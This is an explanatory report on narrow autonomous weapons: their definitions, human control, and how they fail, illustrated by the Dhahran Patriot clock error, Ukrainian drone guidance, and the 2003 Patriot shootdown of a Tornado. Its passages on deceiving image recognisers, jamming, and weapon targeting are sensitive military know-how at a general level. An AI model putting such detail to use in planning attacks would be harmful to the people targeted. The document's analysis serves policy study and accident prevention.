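# Failure modes and human control of narrow autonomous weapons

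## What a narrow autonomous weapon is

A narrow autonomous weapon is a weapon for one kind of military task, such as shooting down missiles or striking vehicles. Once a person has switched it on, it selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. One example is the close-in gun on a warship, such as the American Phalanx, a rapid-firing cannon with its own radar, designed to destroy incoming missiles at the end of their flight. Sailors put the gun into automatic mode when they expect an attack. The radar and a computer then find the missile, aim the barrels and open fire. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in ten seconds, which leaves a crew little time to confirm each shot.

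### Autonomy by function

Any attack involves four functions: searching an area, identifying what is there, deciding whether to attack it, and carrying out the attack. Engineers can automate each one separately. Radars that search by themselves and missiles that steer themselves are both old, and neither makes a weapon autonomous while a person still decides whether to attack. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that an operator keep control over the choice of targets in a semi-autonomous weapon. On that condition, the machine may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to operators, rank the targets that operators have chosen, time the shot, and home in at the end.

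A simple weapon may therefore be autonomous even when a more complex one is not. The table shows how tasks are usually divided between people and machines. It is somewhat simplified, since a drone pilot, for instance, gets a lot of help from sensors.

| System | Search | Identify | Decide | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Homing missile with a human-chosen target | Person | Person | Person | Machine |
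| Decision-support system | Machine | Machine | Person | A separate weapon |
| Close-in gun in automatic mode | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

### Two definitions

International forums have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but two definitions come up more often than most.

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it, and each such use of force is an engagement. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the department had dropped the word "human" before "operator" from its 2012 wording. The change matters little, since the department also defines an operator as a person. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive within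 90 days in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise describes weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, and also explains how they do so. After a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers the use of force based on a generalised "target profile". The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

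Both count the close-in gun as autonomous, even when an operator sits beside it with the power to stop it. They disagree about certain missiles. The Department of Defense treats a target as selected by a person if the person picked out an individual object or a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla. A class of ship does not count as such a group, so a missile fired at any frigate of a given type is autonomous, while one fired at a particular flotilla is semi-autonomous. The department also counts a missile that locks on only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's tactics maximize the chance that its seeker will find only the chosen ships when it switches on.

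The ICRC also excludes weapons that only lock on to pre-defined targets. But a missile that reaches a group of ships and selects one to attack by matching its radar signature seems to meet the ICRC's description, regardless of what the crew expected it to find. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military AI systems, lists an American anti-ship missile of roughly this sort, the LRASM, among autonomous weapons already in use. The disagreement is about whether a crew's well-founded expectation counts as a human choice of target.

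The two definitions also differ on mines. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because a footstep or a passing vehicle sets them off with no operator involved. The Department of Defense excludes them from its directive. The ICRC uses its definition to argue for a treaty and treats the ban on anti-personnel mines as a precedent, while the department uses its own to decide which new weapons must go to senior officials for approval.

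Both definitions also classify individual weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects to this and proposes treating the whole chain of software, from sensor to strike, as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing terms instead. The CSIS objection has some force for weapons that take their targets from a network, but it changes little for a gun that is mounted on one ship and has its own radar.

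### Drones, decision aids and general-purpose AI

A drone has no pilot on board, but it is not necessarily an autonomous weapon. A remote operator may make every decision about targets and force, even if the aircraft holds its own course and altitude. Autonomous navigation alone does not make a weapon autonomous under the ICRC's definition.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a human to decide on. The ICRC also excludes these systems from its definition. The software can strongly influence the person's choice, but someone still has to order the attack and a weapon has to carry it out.

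General-purpose AI models differ even more from narrow autonomous weapons. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can draft a letter, write a program or summarise a report, and its users keep finding new tasks for it. Wood and colleagues mention such models in military staffs, where vendors advertise them for writing briefings. A close-in gun only shoots at fast objects that come towards the ship, and its crew cannot instruct it to do anything else.

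Narrowness is a matter of degree, and the clear cases are weapons with one job and a short list of things they may shoot at. Wood and colleagues describe aircraft under development, including Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat and the Turkish Kizilelma, that developers intend to perform a range of tasks on their own, from navigation to choosing and attacking targets, mostly as "wingmen" to a human pilot. An aircraft that receives a broad goal and plans its own attack is much less narrow than the gun, although it is still a machine for air combat.

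Many of the clear cases use no machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples. Air-defence systems with autonomous modes generally run on simple rule-based software, according to a Red Cross text reproduced on the website Derechos. An engineer writes conditions for speed, height and course, and the computer checks each radar track against them.

Some newer weapons use machine learning. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, with an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames, which can capture a fixed target in an emergency without the operator. Wood and colleagues are unimpressed by that number because it equals only about nine and a quarter hours of film at 24 frames a second, or under four hours at 60. The comparison is a little unfair, since 800,000 well-chosen stills would be far more varied than that much film.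 But the number of frames alone is not evidence that they cover the weather, terrain and camouflage the missile will encounter.

### Four types

**Close-in guns** protect a single ship against missiles that have got past its other defences. On land, active protection systems similarly shoot down rockets and shells just before they hit an armoured vehicle. Both work at very short range against objects that carry no people.

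**Area air defence** covers a much larger space, using guided missiles fired from warships or from ground batteries such as the American Patriot. Crews can approve each launch or let an automatic mode run the sequence. Friendly and civilian aircraft often fly in the same airspace, so telling one radar track from another is harder and more consequential than it is for the gun.

**Loitering munitions** are small aircraft with a warhead that circle over an area in search of a target and then dive into it. The Israeli Harpy searches for enemy radar emissions, and other models look for vehicles. With some models, an operator chooses the target over a video link, so not all loitering munitions are autonomous.

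**Drones with "last mile" autonomy** normally fly under a pilot's control and finish the attack alone if jamming cuts the radio link. Ukrainian firms developed modules for this to counter Russian electronic warfare. One manufacturer, TAF Drones, advertises precise targeting even after communication is lost or while the target is moving. If the pilot had already marked the target, the drone is closer to a homing missile. It is an autonomous weapon in the full sense only if it picks a target itself, so Wood and colleagues hold that such drones are often not properly autonomous weapons.

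### The loop, the target profile and the operating envelope

Writers on these weapons usually describe the human role by its relation to a "loop", the repeated cycle of finding, deciding and shooting. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, sets out the three standard cases, which the close-in gun can illustrate. With a human in the loop, the gun tracks a missile but waits for an operator to approve the shot. With a human on the loop, the gun fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can watch the gun and intervene in time.

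The same gun can move from one case to another within minutes, because the labels describe how a crew is using it and how much time they have. Scharre stresses the delay between the moment a system starts to go wrong and the moment a person corrects it. The operator may take a while to notice the problem. If a gun fires 50 rounds a second and its operator takes four seconds to recognise a wrong target and press the stop button, the gun will have fired 200 rounds by then. If the whole engagement lasts only three seconds, the operator cannot intervene in time and is in practice out of the loop, even if officially on it.

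The terms are not quite uniform either. Bloomberg reporters read an unpublished April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine, and their report on NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a definition of "human in the loop" systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions". This requires less of the human than approving each attack. A sailor who switches the gun to automatic has initiated an action, but is on the loop at best by Scharre's account.

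The target profile is the sensor pattern that a weapon treats as a target, such as a shape, a heat signature, a speed or a radar return. ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the basic mechanism as a match between this profile and what the sensors detect. For the close-in gun, a simple profile might be any object above a certain speed and below a certain height whose course will bring it close to the ship. A radar can measure speed, height and course but not hostility, so the profile serves as a proxy for it. A friendly jet that flies low and fast towards the ship may fit the profile, and an enemy missile on an unusual path may not. Better sensors help, but engineers still have to choose between a tighter profile, which spares more jets but lets more missiles through, and a looser one, which does the opposite.

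The third term, a weapon's operating envelope, is the set of conditions, places, target types and durations for which its makers designed and tested it. It matters because a profile that works well in one place may work badly in another. The Department of Defense's glossary does not define the term, but the department includes much of this in its list of changes that can require a new review of an approved weapon: changes to the algorithms, the missions, the environment, the set of targets or the countermeasures expected from an enemy. The department also wants engagements to stay within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions.

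For the gun, the envelope might be open water, incoming missiles and an alert of a few hours. Suppose the ship then docks in a harbour near a civilian airport and the crew leaves the gun in automatic mode. The low objects flying towards the ship now include helicopters and airliners, and rounds that miss fall on a town. The gun is outside its envelope, although nothing in it has changed or failed. Unless its designers built in a position check, only the crew can notice.

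### What is known about current use

The general pattern of how armed forces use autonomous weapons in 2025 and 2026 is clearer than the details. According to the ICRC, they typically use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships. Most of these weapons operate where no civilians are present or where barriers keep them out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have an operator who supervises them in real time. Mines are the exception and have long been used much more loosely. The ICRC also sees armed forces starting to use autonomous weapons, including offensive ones such as loitering munitions, against more kinds of targets and in more situations. The record of supervised naval guns is weak evidence about these offensive weapons.

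The revised US doctrine that Bloomberg reported on envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and it states that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Yet the department's own directive has a category for supervised weapons that select and engage targets to defend ships and bases. The official may not have counted rule-based software as AI, which would reconcile the response with the directive, but then the assurance would not cover the close-in gun.

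Accounts of the history of autonomous weapons also depend on how the term is defined. Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", and Wood and colleagues wrote ten years later that they had existed for decades. Close-in guns were in service well before 2016, so the two statements must differ partly because they use the term differently.

Much less is public about individual attacks. The Turkish broadcaster A News, in a report on the Geneva talks about these weapons, notes that available information does not always show how far a human was involved. Manufacturers' descriptions show that last-mile drones are on sale, but not how often the drones finish an attack alone or hit the wrong target. Wood and colleagues admit that they make educated guesses where systems are secret. Battlefield video is little help, because a drone striking a lorry looks much the same whether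 a pilot or a computer steered it for the last few seconds. The weapon's mode settings and engagement logs would be better evidence, but armed forces seldom publish them.

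## How a single weapon malfunctions

A weapon can go wrong by attacking something its operators did not mean to attack, or by failing to attack when they need it to. The Department of Defense counts both as failures, since its directive defines failure as any loss of intended function. The directive's list of causes includes malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Under the directive, developers must reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level, but not by building a weapon that never engages targets.

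### Four kinds of failure

Human error aside, most of these causes fall into four kinds. The simplest is a broken part or a software error. A cooling pump fails and the radar shuts down, or a line of code does something its programmer didn't intend. Long programs nearly always contain such errors. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 for some software after rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lower rate would leave between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. NASA eliminated the errors in the space shuttle's software, but that program had only about 500,000 lines and took teams of engineers a great deal of work. Software for a gun that follows a short list of rules should be easier to check than a fighter's.

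A weapon can also work exactly as specified and still attack the wrong target, because the specification was wrong. For example, a close-in gun whose rule is to fire at low, fast aircraft may fire at a friendly jet. A technician who inspects the gun afterwards will find nothing to repair. The Patriot's shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003 were partly failures of this kind.

Drones that recognise vehicles have a similar weakness. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes a Ukrainian add-on module called ZIR. Its software recognises civilian cars, minivans and trucks as well as tanks and artillery. A camera can show that a vehicle is a minivan, but usually not whose it is. An instruction to attack any minivan on a certain road would therefore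 be a poor specification even if the software recognised minivans perfectly.

Third, a weapon may encounter conditions outside its operating envelope. Eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, and Scharre writes that the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft as well. Although the date line's location was well known, testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

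Finally, an enemy may jam or deceive the weapon. Jamming hides a signal in noise, spoofing supplies a false signal, and a decoy gives the sensors something that resembles a target. The weapon may be working properly when this happens. Unlike bad weather, an enemy looks for the weapon's mistakes and repeats whatever causes them.

Real cases often combine two of these. The F-22s had a programming error that did no harm until they flew somewhere new. Machine learning also makes it harder to distinguish a broken program from a wrong specification, because the target profile is learned in training, not written by an engineer. If the trained system flags tractors as tanks, nobody can point to a faulty line of code. Sorting failures is still useful because they need different remedies. For example, a software patch does not help when a commander has put a working weapon in the wrong place.

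### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. It wounded another 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery that should have stopped the missile never fired. The main account of the failure is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditors of the US Congress, who checked the Army's explanation against the program itself.

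The Patriot's radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects an object with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next and sets a "range gate", a limited area of sky around that spot. The system then processes only what appears inside the gate and treats an object there as a confirmed Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system has no target to shoot at.

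The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last radar detection. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and the computer had to multiply that count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, one tenth is a fraction that never ends, as one third is in decimal. The computer's registers, where it held the numbers it was working on, had room for only 24 bits, so the program cut the fraction short. The stored value was too small by about one part in a million (2⁻²⁰), or roughly 0.0000000954 seconds for each tick of the clock. After 100 hours the clock had ticked 3.6 million times:

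3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 s ≈ 0.34 s

GAO calculated how far the gate would shift from the centre of the target as the error grew.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

According to the Army's Patriot project office, the system will not track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50%, which happens after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so its gate was off by five times that limit. The distances in the table imply a missile speed of 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the last distance would be nearer 575 metres, which is still far too large a shift for the system to track the missile.

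There is a gap in this explanation, however. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and not on how long ago somebody switched the system on. If both clock readings are too small by the same third of a second, the error disappears when the computer subtracts one from the other. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, noticed this, made further inquiries and found that the cause was an incomplete repair. Programmers had adapted the old software to fast ballistic missiles, and one of their changes was a more accurate routine for converting clock time. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, and the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer could then subtract a reading with the old error from a reading without it. For two pulses exactly one second apart after 100 hours, the arithmetic is:

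- old conversion for both: 360,000.6567 − 359,999.6567 = 1.0000 s
- new conversion for one only: 360,001.0000 − 359,999.6567 = 1.3433 s

In the second case, the computer searched for the Scud where it would be a third of a second later. If the programmers had left the crude conversion in place everywhere, this error would have been negligible.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's project office received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. The data came from Israel because American commanders had decided against attaching recorders to their own Patriots, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down. The office released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but it did not specify a number of hours, because officials presumed that nobody would run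 a battery until it could no longer track targets. They could have worked out the 20-hour limit from the Israeli figures with simple arithmetic. Rebooting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because wartime transport had taken time to arrange.

The failure at Dhahran therefore came from a coding error that became fatal when the Patriot was used outside the conditions it was designed for. The error was a missing routine, not a gate specified in the wrong place, and GAO does not suggest that the Iraqis deceived the radar. The designers had built the Patriot to move often, to run for only a few hours in one place, and to shoot at aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, but the Scud flew at about Mach 5. After four hours of running, the gate would have shifted by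 around 27 metres, and the battery would probably have tracked the missile. It is less certain that it would have hit it, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about the Patriot's ability to hit Scuds at all. A rule that a person must approve each shot would presumably not have helped, because the battery could not track the missile and so had no shot for anyone to approve.

### Distribution shift

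GAO's auditors could read the Patriot's program and check the faulty calculation. Such a check is much harder with the image recognisers on newer drones. An image recogniser turns pixels into a score for each kind of object and reports a target if the score passes a threshold. Developers run the program on many labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers, often millions of them, until the scores fit the labels, rather than writing the scoring rules themselves. The result usually works on pictures that resemble the training set, but the training guarantees little about how well it works on others.

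Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Suppose developers train a recogniser on photographs of tanks taken in summer. In January the tanks have snow on them, and their crews have welded cages over the turrets to protect against drones. The recogniser may miss these tanks, or it may classify a snow-covered tractor as a tank because snow hides the details that distinguished the two in summer. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) describes a scenario of a ship defending itself, in which poor training data can lead to a missed attack or to an attack on something that is not hostile.

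CSIS found in 2025 that automatic target recognition works well in controlled environments but is less precise in combat. Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade ordinary and infrared cameras, and dense city blocks cause problems even for sophisticated software. CSIS reported that Ukrainian drones recognise targets from up to 2 kilometres away in optimal conditions, but from 1 kilometre on average in combat. These ranges do not measure how many more mistakes the software makes in combat. Few error rates for fielded recognition systems are public, so the size of the problem in current weapons remains uncertain.

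A recogniser's confidence score is a weak safeguard. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which neural networks, the kind of program behind most image recognition, classified images that people see as static or wavy lines. The networks labelled them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Recognisers have improved a lot since then, but the same network still produces both the mistake and the score.

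Wood and Rebera (2026) conclude more generally, in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, that neither users nor developers can reliably see how a large neural network gets from its input to its output. Users and developers may therefore not know which mistakes are possible, and cannot set limits on use that would prevent them. The argument does not apply to rule-based software, which is generally transparent, and may not apply to some small models. Developers can still measure how often a recogniser fails in an expected condition such as fog without knowing why it fails, but testing is less helpful for conditions that nobody thought to include.

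Ukrainian engineers often retrain their models on fresh battlefield data to keep the training set close to current conditions, but each retrained model is in effect a new program that may make new mistakes. Wood and Rebera point out that developers who retrain every few weeks or months may replace a model before anyone has fully reviewed it.

### Deception and jamming

Deception is often distribution shift that an enemy causes on purpose. Both Russia and Ukraine put out inflatable tanks and dummy artillery and camouflage the real ones. CSIS's summary says AI counters decoys that fool the human eye, but its list of current problems includes decoys that fool both algorithms and operators. Both can be true at different times, since a recogniser that has learned last month's decoys will do well until the enemy changes them. Test results for deception therefore go out of date faster than test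 results for weather. A recogniser that passed its winter trials last year will probably still work in snow, but an enemy who has captured a few drones may have found a weakness that no trial revealed.

Adding a second kind of sensor makes deception harder, unless the same trick fools both sensors. An inflatable tank, for example, may look real in daylight but have the wrong temperature. The American firm Skydio sells Ukraine a reconnaissance drone with a thermal camera that helps operators judge whether a vehicle has been running recently.

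A deceived drone may waste its warhead on an inflatable tank, or miss a camouflaged tank that goes on to kill people. Worse, false signals or altered appearances could lead a weapon to attack civilians or its own side.

Jamming mostly interferes with the radio link to the operator and the satellite signals that a drone uses to navigate. An earlier Skydio drone, the X2, used fixed radio frequencies. The company had designed it around American requirements from the early 2010s, when the expected battlefields were places like Iraq and Afghanistan, with little or no jamming. In Ukraine the drones lost contact with their operators and got a bad reputation. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, described frequent interference from Ukraine's own jammers as well.

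A remotely piloted drone that loses its link usually misses. If a drone can finish the attack alone, jamming may cut off the only person who could have stopped it while the attack continues. The designers decide whether the drone should then carry on or break off. The chance of a wrong attack also depends on how many real targets there are, which neither the designers nor the enemy fully controls.

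### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose a weapon searches an area with 10,000 objects, such as cars, tractors, sheds and rocks, of which 50 are real targets. Its recogniser finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Because harmless objects far outnumber targets, it will flag about 100 of them and about 48 targets, so about two thirds of its alarms will be false. If bad weather or an unfamiliar landscape raises the rate of false flags to 5%, fewer than one alarm in ten will be correct.

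| | 1% false flags | 5% false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Targets flagged (95% of 50) | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Other objects flagged (of 9,950) | 99.5 | 497.5 |
| All alarms | 147 | 545 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 32% | 9% |

The half objects are averages over many such areas. In general, if *b* is the share of objects that are targets (the base rate), *d* the share of targets that the recogniser finds, and *f* the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, then

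share of alarms that are right = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The base rate, or the share of objects that are targets, matters as much as the quality of the recogniser. In an area where 5,000 of the 10,000 objects are targets, the same device, with 1% false flags, will flag 4,750 targets and 50 other objects, so 99% of its alarms are right. A weapon may thus do very well against an armoured column in open country and badly near a town, even if it recognises tanks equally well in both places. To get 90% of its alarms right in the original area, the device would have to flag only about one harmless object in 1,900.

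A second check could greatly reduce false alarms. If another recogniser with the same error rates checked the 147 alarms, it would confirm about 45 targets and one false alarm, so 98% of the confirmed alarms would be correct. But this assumes that the two recognisers err independently. If snow on a tractor fools both, the second check helps little, and checking again with the same recogniser helps even less.

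The effect of a false alarm depends on whether anyone checks it. Wood and Rebera give the example of a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a guard decides what to do next, he looks at the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. If the same recogniser is part of an autonomous weapon, the weapon may attack the person. In the example with 1% false flags, a weapon that attacked everything it flagged would attack about 100 wrong targets and 48 right ones.

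The calculation applies to weapons that search for targets on their own. It applies much less to a drone whose pilot has already picked out one tank, and most of the evidence from Ukraine is about drones of that sort.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

The most common strike drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies through a live video feed. With "last mile" autonomy, the drone flies the final stretch by itself after the pilot locks on to a target. Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, puts this stretch at the last several hundred metres. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russian developers say their Tyuvik drone works in a similar way, with operators determining the target and the drone finishing the attack.

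Letting a computer on the drone steer it to a locked target should work better than manual control. Jammers around valuable equipment often cover only a few hundred metres, so a drone that locks on from outside that area no longer needs its radio link. The onboard computer also avoids the delay in the pilot's video, which CSIS reports may be two or three seconds. A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time.

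CSIS puts the improvement in success rate at three to four times, from 10–20% to 70–80%. The Christian Science Monitor reported other figures from an unnamed Ukrainian official who spoke to Reuters in July 2024.

| Type of attack | Success or hit rate | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Most manual missions | 10–15% | Frontline operators interviewed by CSIS |
| Manual, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | The same operators |
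| Manual, most units | 30–50%, as low as 10% for new pilots | Ukrainian official |
| Autonomous guidance | 70–80% | CSIS, no measurer named in its summary |
| AI-operated | About 80% | The official's prediction |

None of these figures comes from a controlled measurement. The manual figures are estimates by people with direct experience, and they agree roughly on beginners and skilled pilots but not on the typical case. The figure for autonomous guidance is less well supported, because CSIS gives it in its summary without a number of flights or a definition of success, and many of the people it interviewed make or use the equipment. The official had predicted about 80% about eight months earlier. The prediction may have come true, or people may have kept repeating the same hopeful number.

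The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Going from 10–20% to 70–80% would be a 3.5- to 8-fold improvement, which only just overlaps with CSIS's "three to four times". Compared with highly skilled pilots, the gain would be roughly 1.5- to 2.5-fold. CSIS adds that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, but this follows from the percentages and isn't separate evidence. At a 12% success rate, a unit needs about eight drones per hit on average, and at 75% it needs between one and two.

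Even an accurate rate could overstate how well these drones usually perform. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, compared with a total of nearly two million drones that year, so the early users may have been unusually good units or had unusually suitable targets. Operators also accept a hit within a "reasonable impact radius", so a drone is likely to strike a tank, but not necessarily where the hit will destroy it.

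Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI guidance became common on small FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, and that it has largely solved the jamming problem. The guidance probably does help, since armed forces under this much pressure would be unlikely to keep using it otherwise, but how much it helps is unclear. A fair test would compare logs of every launch, with and without the guidance module, for similar pilots, targets and levels of jamming.

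Such a test would still measure only whether the drone reached what the pilot had marked, not how often the pilot had marked the wrong thing or how well a drone would choose for itself. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* describes a pilot who hit what "appeared to be" a Russian tank at about 20 kilometres and was certain that he could not have done so without AI guidance.

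## Accidents with automated air defences

Air defences have the longest public record of any automated weapon. When a missile battery or warship shoots down a friendly or civilian aircraft, the loss is hard to hide, and the government responsible usually orders an inquiry. The best documented cases are two fratricides (attacks on one's own or allied forces) by Patriot batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

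### How crews came to trust the Patriot

A Patriot crew can run its battery in semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode. The fullest account of how crews used these modes is John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the system in the late 1970s.

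Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission, Safeguard's computer controlled most of the battle, which was reasonable for the first minutes of a nuclear war. A Patriot works in lower and much busier airspace, where a computer can more easily misidentify objects. Hawley calls the Patriot's firing rules "brittle", meaning that they work badly for unusual or ambiguous tracks. The Army originally told crews not to use automatic mode.

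That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode against Scuds because engagements with ballistic missiles are too fast and complicated for a person to run step by step. According to Hawley, the Army then became complacent, kept relying on automatic mode, and used less experienced crews with less training. He had warned against this in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

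The evidence rests partly on Hawley's own word, because the paper was not published until 2005, after the accidents. But the Army's own briefing on the accidents supports him about training. In the briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air "have atrophied".

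The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in Iraq. The batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. They had no orders to defend against aircraft. In 30 days they engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the board judged eight of these engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot units, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged.

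With targets this rare, even a tiny error rate can make a large share of engagements mistaken. Suppose the radars observed each flight 50 times, for a total of about two million observations. One fatal mistake per million would then produce two shootdowns. The Patriots carried out 11 engagements, including the two against aircraft, so 18% would be mistaken.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent from about 18,000 feet towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew fired and hit the Tornado, killing its pilot and navigator instantly.

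*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) gives the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, whose evidence included the flight recorder, the wreckage and statements from witnesses of both countries. The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and by the lack of a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

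IFF failed on both the aircraft and the battery. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted reply, called Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely reason was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. On the ground, the battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but it didn't have the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. They would have helped only if the Tornado could still send a Mode 1 reply, and a power failure may have disabled that too.

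The crew was also isolated because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board believed that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. It calls this isolation "autonomous" operation, a term that here refers to a battery working apart from its headquarters, not to a weapon in automatic mode.

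The crew had about a minute to decide. Their rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats but not how to spot false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But if it had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them.

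Meanwhile, the Tornado's crew was following the published speeds and heights for the return, which planners had set without considering where the Patriots were. There was a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew didn't know that theirs had failed.

It is not entirely clear whether the crew or the system launched the missile. The Ministry of Defence states that the crew did, while the Defense Science Board describes the Patriot's operation in Iraq as largely automatic. The crew may have pressed a button or merely let a launch proceed. The difference may have been small, since they had one minute to act, no IFF reply and little evidence beyond the computer's label.

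US Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, ran its own investigation. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it concluded that the failed IFF on the aircraft had led the Patriot to misidentify it, and that the crew was not negligent. The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but it listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot and its crew. Each country's public account gave more weight to problems with the other's equipment. The British list is more useful because it identifies several points at which someone could have prevented the deaths even with a failed transponder.

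### The F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but no one was hurt. According to Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, pilots were already afraid to fly near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before a battery fired. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby. The computer could still process a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

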